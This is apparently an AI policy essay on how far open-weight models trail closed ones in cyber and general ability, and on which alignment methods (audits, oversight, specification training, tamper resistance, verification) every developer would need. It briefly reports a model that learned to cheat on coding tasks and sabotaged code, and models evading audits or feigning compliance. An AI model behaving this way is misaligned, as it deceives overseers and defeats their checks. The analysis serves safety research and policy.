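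US government tests support that warning. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2's general ability was similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, while its cyber ability was similar to that of one from February 2026. The model was therefore about six months behind in general ability and four months behind in cyber ability.

| Source | Models | Skill | Lag |
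|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| AISI | Open models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
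| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

Some reports still give a lag of six to twelve months, including Casper and colleagues' paper on open-weight risks, which cites work from 2024 and 2025. The age of those sources only partly explains the longer estimate, since Epoch AI found an average lag of three months over much of the same period. Estimates also depend on the choice of test and the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

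The newest figure for the cyber lag is Barry's, from 16 October 2026. It is higher than most of AISI's range, but this doesn't prove that the lag grew over the summer, because Barry used a different set of tests. A longer lag would still be unsurprising. AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had recorded in two closed models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and said its July results couldn't predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

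### What the figures conceal

Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. Developers of closed models also keep some of their strongest models private, and Epoch AI can't score a model that has no public results.

Two models with similar overall scores may also differ in reliability. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, puts GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability in a similar range to that of closed models from several months earlier, but finds it less reliable. In one set of long attack scenarios, GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages but never finished a whole scenario.

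Low reliability matters less if attempts are cheap. AISI paid for up to 100 million tokens per attempt at its simulated network. At advertised prices, that cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker whose model succeeds one time in ten needs 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, which would cost about $1,000 at GLM-5.2's price. On a real network, the first few failures might alert somebody, but AISI's network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

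Those prices are for models that run on a company's servers. Running a large model privately at full strength requires expensive chips, so a published capability takes longer to reach every home computer, though perhaps not much longer. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

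The lag may also depend on what closed developers sell. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is much weaker at cyber attacks than the leading US models. A closed model that refuses to write attacks gives a developer training on its outputs few examples to learn from. If so, the lag should be longest for the abilities that closed developers guard most, and should grow if they withhold a model altogether. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since Moonshot may have spent less effort on those skills.

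Finally, a developer can lengthen the measured lag by keeping its weights private. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but not those of Muse Spark, which came out on 8 April 2026 and scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index. The best open-weight model that month, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. Closed models had first passed Muse Spark's score in early February, so if Meta had published the weights, the lag that April would have been about two months. A single company could therefore shorten the measured lag overnight by releasing the weights of a model it had kept private.

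### A buffer for adaptation

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. In a 2025 essay, she argues that trying to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands is the wrong approach to misuse, because each capability gets cheaper until the attempt fails. She would instead use the buffer to make society more resilient.

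In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why to expect a buffer. Better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. More people can then afford to reach that level (the *access effect*), and everyone, including the biggest spender, gets a better model for the same money (the *performance effect*).

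Suppose training a model with some dangerous skill costs $1 billion today and the cost falls by two-thirds every year (both figures are invented). After two years it costs $111 million, and after four years $12 million, so many more organisations can afford it. A company that still spends $1 billion after two years can train a model that would have cost $9 billion at the start, so it will probably discover the next dangerous skill first. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest developers have a particular duty to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, while governments prepare for those capabilities to spread.

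Publishing weights makes the access effect much faster, because people pay only to run the finished model instead of paying to train one. In the example, the cost of the skill would otherwise take four years to fall to $12 million. If an open-weight developer reaches that skill in six months and publishes the weights, almost anyone can use it from then on.

The leading developer can use the adaptation buffer without its followers' help, by testing its model, warning people and giving defenders early access. But the warnings only protect people once the potential targets act on them, including software companies, hospitals and governments, and there are far more potential targets than AI developers.

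Companies close behind the leader can also shorten the buffer. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and kept it from the public, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the other model in AISI's April results. This was less dangerous than publishing weights, because GPT-5.5 was closed and had safeguards. But after the release, Anthropic's restriction on access protected the public only as well as OpenAI's safeguards did.

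### Mythos Preview and its open-weight equals

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, and Mythos Preview provides a way to test this. In April 2026 it became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack. If the estimate is right, an equally capable open-weight model should have appeared between August and November.

An open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, finished the attack sooner than that. British and American government testers evaluated it in July, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 27 July, just after the tests and less than four months after Anthropic's announcement.

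Kimi K3 trails the best closed models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while two of those models finished it in six and seven out of ten. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so 20 times on average. Ten attempts are too few to measure reliability well, since a model that finishes one in ten might have a true success rate below 1% or above 40%.

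The stronger candidate is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the weights would follow two weeks later. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model to Mythos Preview. Both can build complete attacks without human help, and the paper concludes that models of similar capability to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". If so, GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos Preview by just under five months, well within AISI's range.

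That paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open-weight models look dangerous. Barry's estimate of six to seven months suggests a longer lag. It puts GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the leading models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Barry combines several tests into one score, while Fasano and colleagues focus on building attacks. A model can match Mythos Preview at building attacks, the task that worries people most, and still trail it overall.

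Mythos Preview was also unusually far ahead, which should have given defenders longer. According to an Epoch AI newsletter summarised in jc-aiwiki, a collection of research notes, it was about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks. If closed models had reached its level at the usual pace, in November 2026, and open models had followed four to seven months later, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between March and June 2027. Even on a cautious reading of GLM-5.3's abilities, open models have come close much sooner than that. A leading developer shouldn't assume that a big jump in capability will give defenders a correspondingly long interval.

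Another interval has already begun. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a better-protected simulated network in every run they completed, even though no attack route had been planted. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The test had serious limits, including disabled safeguards, no human defenders and a configuration mistake that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

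AISI announced this result on 1 December, but GPT-6 Astra came out in September. The lag runs from the closed model's release, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match Astra between January and April 2027. Defenders who first heard of the danger in December would have one to four months before then.

### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months.

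These are large numbers, but it is hard to know how much of the gain came from early access to a better model. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the Epoch AI newsletter, spending on the search for flaws also surged. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The number of vulnerabilities found also doesn't measure how many of them defenders fixed, or how many users installed the fixes.

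Installing fixes is now the weakest stage. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed it is still exposed. Working out an attack from a fix used to require scarce experts, but Anthropic reports that frontier models have largely removed that need. Epoch AI found that by October GLM-5.3 could do this too, turning Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each before users had received the updates. Finding and fixing more flaws therefore helps attackers for a while, unless updates also reach users faster.

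*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models, whereas Z.ai's restriction was temporary. Registration can continue to limit access to the newest capabilities after an open-weight model has caught up with the older ones. But it also lets a company choose who gets a head start, and a small hospital is less likely to be chosen than a large software firm.

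Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that restriction had already failed by June. In the same week, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare. Uren reads this as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful attack tools from malicious users. GLM-5.2 had come out only days before, and later government tests show that it was well short of the best closed models. Restriction was therefore still delaying access to capabilities at that level in June, even if it couldn't do so for long.

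Within nine days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could use it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Defenders can be quick too. Hugging Face used the same model to help protect itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

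### Harms that months are enough for

The same interval can be long enough for one defender and too short for another. If defenders need *P* months to prepare for a capability and open-weight models have it after *L* months, the defenders are exposed for *P* − *L* months when *P* is greater than *L*. Suppose *L* is five. A browser maker that can find, fix and distribute updates in two months has three months to spare, while a hospital like Papadatos's that needs a year to replace old equipment is exposed for seven months.

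The hospital's problem gets worse if another dangerous capability arrives before it finishes preparing. If the hospital started in April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared, it would finish in April 2027. By then, an open-weight model might match GPT-6 Astra, and preparations for Mythos Preview might not be enough. The hospital would do better to choose protection that doesn't depend on the attacker's exact skill, such as backups kept off the network.

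The easiest harms to prepare for in a few months are those that one organisation can prevent for many others at once. The best example is attacks on widely used, well-maintained software. Attacks on neglected or specialised systems are much harder to prepare for, because someone must find, test and update each system. Fraud and manipulation may be harder still, because the defence depends partly on people changing their habits.

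Biological defences take much longer than five months to build, and a country may not have even that long. AISI measured the lag only for cyber skills, and the lag for biology could be shorter or longer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models in its comparison. Preparation for biological harm therefore has to start before a leading developer finds the capability.

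An interval of months offers even less protection against misaligned copies of a published model. Defenders can look for a known software flaw, but they don't know what goals such a copy would have or how it would pursue them. The leader could use the time to study misalignment in its own, more capable model and warn people what to look for, but this would help only if the copies were misaligned in similar ways.

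## Sorting research agendas by who has to use them

Alignment researchers hope for different futures, and a method that works in one may be useless in another. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, compared five "success stories", scenarios in which a line of research helps bring about a good outcome.

- *Sovereign Singleton*: an autonomous, superhuman AI takes over the world and runs it according to human values.
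- *Pivotal Tool*: people use an obedient AI for one decisive act, such as shutting down every rival project, and it then waits for instructions.
- *Corrigible Contender*: AIs that act on their users' current wishes compete successfully with other AIs, including unaligned ones.
- *Interim Quality-of-Life Improver*: world powers agree to hold AI back, and people use fairly safe, limited systems to cure diseases and solve other problems while researchers work on something better.
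- *Research Assistant*: a project with a small lead uses AI to speed up its research, which gives it a larger lead and a way to reach one of the other outcomes.

Dai rated each of them on several points, four of which bear on who has to use an alignment method.

| | Sovereign Singleton | Pivotal Tool | Corrigible Contender | Quality-of-Life Improver | Research Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
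| Capability advantage needed | High | High | None | None | Low |
| Tolerates capability lost to safety | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| Assumes strong global coordination | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Only a few people have access | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The Pivotal Tool has to finish its task before any rival can interfere, so it needs a large lead. That lead also allows it to be slow or expensive. If its developer is two years ahead and takes one year to make the AI safe, the developer still acts first and has no rivals to keep up with afterwards. The Corrigible Contender operates alongside rivals, so it needs no lead, but an alignment tax would put its users at a disadvantage for as long as the competition lasted. Methods for the Contender therefore have to add little enough expense and delay for many developers to adopt them, whereas only one developer has to use a method for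 the Pivotal Tool.

The Quality-of-Life Improver doesn't need a lead, and it can work even if safety measures make it less competitive, because an agreement holds everyone else back. Rohin Shah, who gave Dai the idea for this outcome, considered it an open question how much coordination it needed. Countries would need little if limited AI turned out to be competitive anyway, and a lot if powerful unaligned AI turned out to be very easy to build.

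Dai also rated how much each outcome depends on people using AI wisely, and rated the Pivotal Tool's dependence as high. One reader disagreed, imagining competent and cautious people in charge of it. Dai answered that such people would be less likely to judge badly, but the plan would depend on their judgment just as much. After the decisive act, they would have an extremely powerful, obedient AI that many governments would want to seize.

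### Four questions for any agenda

Dai's table compares outcomes. To find the adoption requirement of a particular research agenda, one can ask four questions about it:

1. Can a follower that doesn't use the method still cause the harm?
2. Can the leader's success prevent that harm?
3. Will followers adopt the method at its cost?
4. Does the method survive release of the weights?

Only the leading developer needs a method if other developers can't cause the harm it addresses, or if the leader can prevent that harm. Otherwise every capable developer needs it. How burdensome the method is determines whether they will adopt it voluntarily or only when a law requires it. The effect of publication determines whether "every developer" means a list of companies or anyone with a copy of the weights.

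In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025), of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues for expecting a universal requirement. He points out that the number of developers at or near the frontier is growing, and says that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model". He wants safety for every model above an absolute threshold of danger, however far it is behind the best one. He thinks the threshold could rise as society becomes more resilient, but shouldn't rise just because somebody has released a more capable model.

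Without international regulation, Gleave thinks researchers should aim for methods so good that everyone wants them, as happened with RLHF. But such a method can also make models more capable, as RLHF did, and so shorten the leader's lead. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and that their "pragmatic" work helped the three leading companies push towards AGI. Gleave thinks safety could also spread through customer demand, because many customers would accept a slightly less capable model that didn't lie about whether it had finished a task. But they can't see how models compare on this, and better comparisons could make honesty profitable without making models more capable.

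In all six agendas below, a follower that doesn't use the method can still cause the harm. The answers to the other three questions vary by agenda.

### Automated alignment research

In this agenda, a developer has its AI work out how to align more capable successors. Shah and colleagues expect to give AI more of the safety work if AI begins to accelerate its own development, because people would then have very little time to notice problems and react. They say a developer could adapt their approach to produce an AI that does safety research, though that isn't its main purpose.

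Only one developer has to do this research. The followers' systems remain just as dangerous until the research produces something that changes them or protects people from them. Followers have little reason to repeat the research if they can read the results, and they will use those results only if the methods take few resources. Publishing a model's weights may let people remove a safeguard based on a discovery, but the discovery itself remains available. If the leader published the research AI itself, followers could also use it for capability research.

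A developer behind the leader might not get much alignment research out of its own AI. Gleave describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks used in the company's real training, then sabotaged code to make future cheating easier. Benchmarks would show whether such a model did capability research well, but people might not notice if it did alignment research badly.

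Only the leading developer needs to do automated alignment research, provided it gets results while it is still ahead. So far, automated researchers have done well when a test could score their work and badly when it couldn't. If that doesn't change, the leader can't count on AI to find an alignment method in time, and every developer will have to rely on existing methods.

### Audits that look inside a model

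*Interpretability* research tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Researchers can use it to audit a model for signs of misalignment that its answers might not reveal. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes combining such audits with many other checks while training early AGI. If a check finds a problem, the company looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training, changes something and tries again. It repeats this until the checks find no problems, and keeps monitoring the model after release.

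The essay argues that about half a dozen good checks would probably catch dangerous misalignment in a system of roughly human ability, even though no single check is likely to be reliable. It acknowledges that repeated attempts might select for a model that evades the checks, and that how much this matters depends on how likely misalignment was to begin with.

For example, suppose 20% of training runs produce a misaligned model, and the audits miss one misaligned model in 20 but never reject an aligned one. Then 81% of models pass, made up of the 80% that are aligned and 1% that are misaligned. A company that retrains until a model passes has a 1.2% chance of ending up with a misaligned one. If 90% of runs produce a misaligned model, only 14.5% of models pass, and about 31% of those are misaligned.

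| Share of runs that go wrong | Average runs before one passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 6.9 | 31% |

These figures assume that the audits work equally well every time, so they leave out the danger that a company gradually learns to train models that pass. They also show that the alignment tax is highest for the developers that most need the audits. Auditing adds little work for a company whose training usually works, but a company whose training usually fails has to repeat it about seven times and still can't trust the result, so it will be tempted to stop auditing.

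The leader's audits can make its own automated researchers safer, but they can't make a follower's model safer unless the follower lets somebody examine it. Anthropic wants developers to share what they learn from each failure, which would help others avoid it. It also says the number of warning signs a company should investigate depends on its competitors, because thorough investigation makes more sense when they aren't already taking much greater risks. So even the leader may audit less carefully if its rivals don't audit at all.

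Publishing a model's weights lets anyone audit it, but a clean audit applies only to the version examined, and people who modify the model for harmful purposes won't ask for a new audit.

Only the leader needs audits at first, to decide whether it can trust its AI with research. Later, every developer with a similarly capable model needs them. The development most likely to change this is a safe way for outsiders to audit rivals' models. An international list of research priorities from 2026 describes systems in which inspectors couldn't copy the model and the developer couldn't see which tests they ran. Researchers know such systems are possible, but few companies use them. If they became common, a few trusted auditors could do the work, and the other developers would only have to give them access and act on their findings.

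### Training a model to follow a written specification

A company can train a model on a specification like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic publish by having people compare answers, or by having a model compare them using the written principles. Anthropic includes both methods in its plan for early AGI and argues that existing techniques like these could, under ideal circumstances, align such a system well enough.

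The leader's well-behaved model doesn't stop a follower from training a badly behaved one. Other developers will probably adopt the technique, because it is fairly cheap and customers like models that behave predictably. But they can use it with different documents, and a model trained to obey a dictator faithfully would still endanger everyone else.

Shah and colleagues see an opportunity for governments here. If developers can train a model towards any target, regulators can require a standard of behaviour too vague to write as a computer program. A law might say, for example, that a model must not help someone plan violence, and leave the developer to train the model to recognise such requests. But some harmful tasks divide into steps that look harmless on their own, so a user could split a task among several models and combine the results, even if each model followed its specification.

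Specification training doesn't reliably last once a model's weights are published, because anyone who retrains the model can use another specification or none. Every developer therefore needs the method and an acceptable specification, and so does everyone who modifies a capable open-weight model. This conclusion could change if evidence shows that a model that follows its specification in tests stops following it once it is capable enough to pretend. In that case, even universal adoption won't be enough, and developers will need audits too.

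### Helping people judge work they can't check alone

*Scalable oversight* means using AI to help people supervise systems whose work they couldn't judge unaided. For example, two AIs might argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, or a weaker but more trustworthy AI might check a stronger one's work. Shah and colleagues call their version *amplified oversight*. They see no reason AI would stop improving at human ability, and expect supervision to get harder as the gap between the AI and its supervisor widens. They propose first improving the supervision, then using it to train the model, then working out which situations the training has to cover for the model to behave well elsewhere.

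For now, better oversight is mainly useful to developers whose models do work that experts struggle to check. The leader will usually reach that point first, and better oversight could help it align a chain of successor models. Followers will probably adopt the method too, since better feedback produces better models. But according to the same 2026 list of priorities, supervising very intelligent systems is valuable for more than safety. A company could also use these methods to build AI too capable for people to monitor reliably.

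Even universal adoption may leave a lot of risk if the method is imperfect. Suppose oversight has a 98% chance (another invented figure) of keeping each new generation aligned. One developer that builds ten generations has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of keeping them all aligned. If five developers each build ten, and their failures are independent, the chance that all fifty generations stay aligned is only 36%. It might then be safer for one careful developer to go ahead while the others wait, although that would concentrate power in its hands.

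Once a developer publishes its weights, anyone can train the model further without supervision, so the original oversight protects only the original version. The leader needs the oversight method first, followed by each developer whose systems become too capable for people to judge. But if oversight improved capabilities much more than safety, spreading the method would bring more developers to the dangerous level sooner, and the leader might do better to keep it private.

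### Protecting published models from retraining

Tamper-resistance researchers try to keep dangerous abilities out of an open-weight model even after someone retrains it. The most promising approach so far is to remove dangerous material from the data before training, as O'Brien and colleagues showed with small models.

Researchers test defences in different ways, so it is hard to say which works best. O'Brien and colleagues compared their tests with earlier ones and found that the studies used different models, data and settings, and that some didn't report how much retraining was tested. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a crisis of "reproducible and realistic evaluation" and offers a common set of tests. It applies nine kinds of tampering, both accidental and deliberate, to 21 open-weight models, including some with special defences.

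This agenda depends less on the leader than on the least careful developer that publishes its model's weights. If the leader keeps its weights private, making them tamper-resistant protects people only if someone steals them, and does nothing about a follower's published model. The leader can still help by developing a good data filter and giving it away. The leader loses little by doing this, because no company gains much from having weapons instructions in its training data, and followers can easily adopt a cheap filter. A follower may still refuse if filtering makes its model worse at legitimate work, as might happen in cyber security.

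Every developer that publishes a sufficiently capable model therefore has to use the method, while other developers have little need for it. A defence that withstood a well-funded team would make the method much more useful, but it still wouldn't protect people from models whose publishers didn't use it. Only better defences in the outside world could remove the need for every publisher to adopt it, by making the models' abilities less dangerous.

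### Checking what developers train

Verification research looks for ways to prove that a developer is keeping its promises without revealing its secrets. The 2026 list of priorities describes chips that could report who is using them, where, for what and how much, in a form that an inspector could trust. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* says much of this research is well suited to being done by AIs, because one team of AIs can try to cheat a monitor while another tries to catch the cheating, which shows whether the monitor works.

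One laboratory can invent verification technology for everyone. The leader could also let inspectors in first, which might reassure rivals that have promised to be careful if the leader is. But inspecting the leader provides no information about secret projects elsewhere, so verification prevents harm only if it covers everyone who could run such a project.

Few developers will volunteer, even if the equipment is cheap, because a company that shows it is following strict rules gains little if its rivals don't have to follow them. A law or treaty would probably have to come first. Companies other than AI developers would also have to take part. If the monitoring is built into chips, the most important adopters are the few companies that make advanced chips and the owners of large data centres, which makes universal adoption more realistic than it sounds.

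Verification has two gaps. Someone who retrains a published model may need too few chips for any inspector to notice. Trustworthy chips can show what a developer ran but not whether the resulting model has the right goals, so inspectors would also need audits. This assessment depends most on how much computing power dangerous AI requires, since verification may not be feasible if a small cluster is enough.

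### Leader first, everyone later

Developers need some methods, such as audits and scalable oversight, only above a certain level of capability. At first only the leader has to use them, but eventually everyone does as other developers reach that level. At present, the best model usually stays on top for about seven weeks, and open-weight models trail by roughly four to seven months. If those gaps held, only one developer would have to use such a method for the first few weeks, and several would soon afterwards. Within about half a year, everyone able to retrain a published model would have to use it.

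A leader working on such a method therefore has to think about its later users from the start. A version that takes 50 experts and half the company's chips may be good enough for the leader's own AI, but followers won't copy it. The leader should probably use some of its lead time to reduce the staff and chips a working method needs, even though this does nothing for its own safety.

The number of developers who need a method can also fall. If the leader's AI helped build strong enough defences against some kind of attack, weaker models without safeguards would no longer be dangerous in that way, and Gleave's threshold would rise.

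### Whether sorting research this way is useful

In a comment on Dai's post, Donald Hobson objected that AI safety research was at such an early stage that most technical work could contribute to most of the success stories. He thought researchers should work on safety in general until they found something usable. Dai agreed to some extent, but replied that particular outcomes seemed to motivate much of the research. For example, work on safe *oracles*, AIs that only answer questions, seemed to him mainly for the Pivotal Tool.

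Hobson's point still holds for basic research. Someone who discovers how to read a model's goals from its internal workings will help a leading developer that wants to trust its automated researchers, a regulator that wants to inspect a follower, and a customer choosing between two open-weight models. That researcher may not need to choose which of them to work for. Who must adopt a method depends on how the discovery is used, and this matters more to the people who apply it. Someone with a finished auditing method has to decide whether to spend the next six months improving it for one company or persuading 12 companies to accept a simpler version.

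| Agenda | Can the leader's success protect others? | Will followers adopt it? | Does it survive release of the weights? | Who has to use it | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated alignment research | Yes, if results come in time | They can copy cheap results | The findings do, but safeguards based on them may not | The leader | AI stays poor at research that no test can score |
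| Interpretability audits | Only if followers allow inspection | Least likely where training often fails | Only for the version that auditors examined | The leader, then every developer with a similar model | Outsiders can audit rivals' models securely |
| Training on a specification | No | Yes, but perhaps with a different specification | No | Every developer, and anyone who modifies a capable open model | Capable models only pretend to comply |
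| Scalable oversight | Partly, by helping to align successors | Probably, because it improves models | No | The leader, then each developer whose models outgrow human judgment | It improves capabilities much more than safety |
| Tamper resistance | No, but the leader can share its filters | Often, if models stay useful | Partly | Every developer that publishes a dangerous model | Outside defences make the abilities harmless |
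| Verification | Only if it covers rivals too | Probably only under a law or treaty | No, if retraining needs few chips | Chipmakers, data-centre owners and every major developer | Dangerous AI needs only a small cluster |
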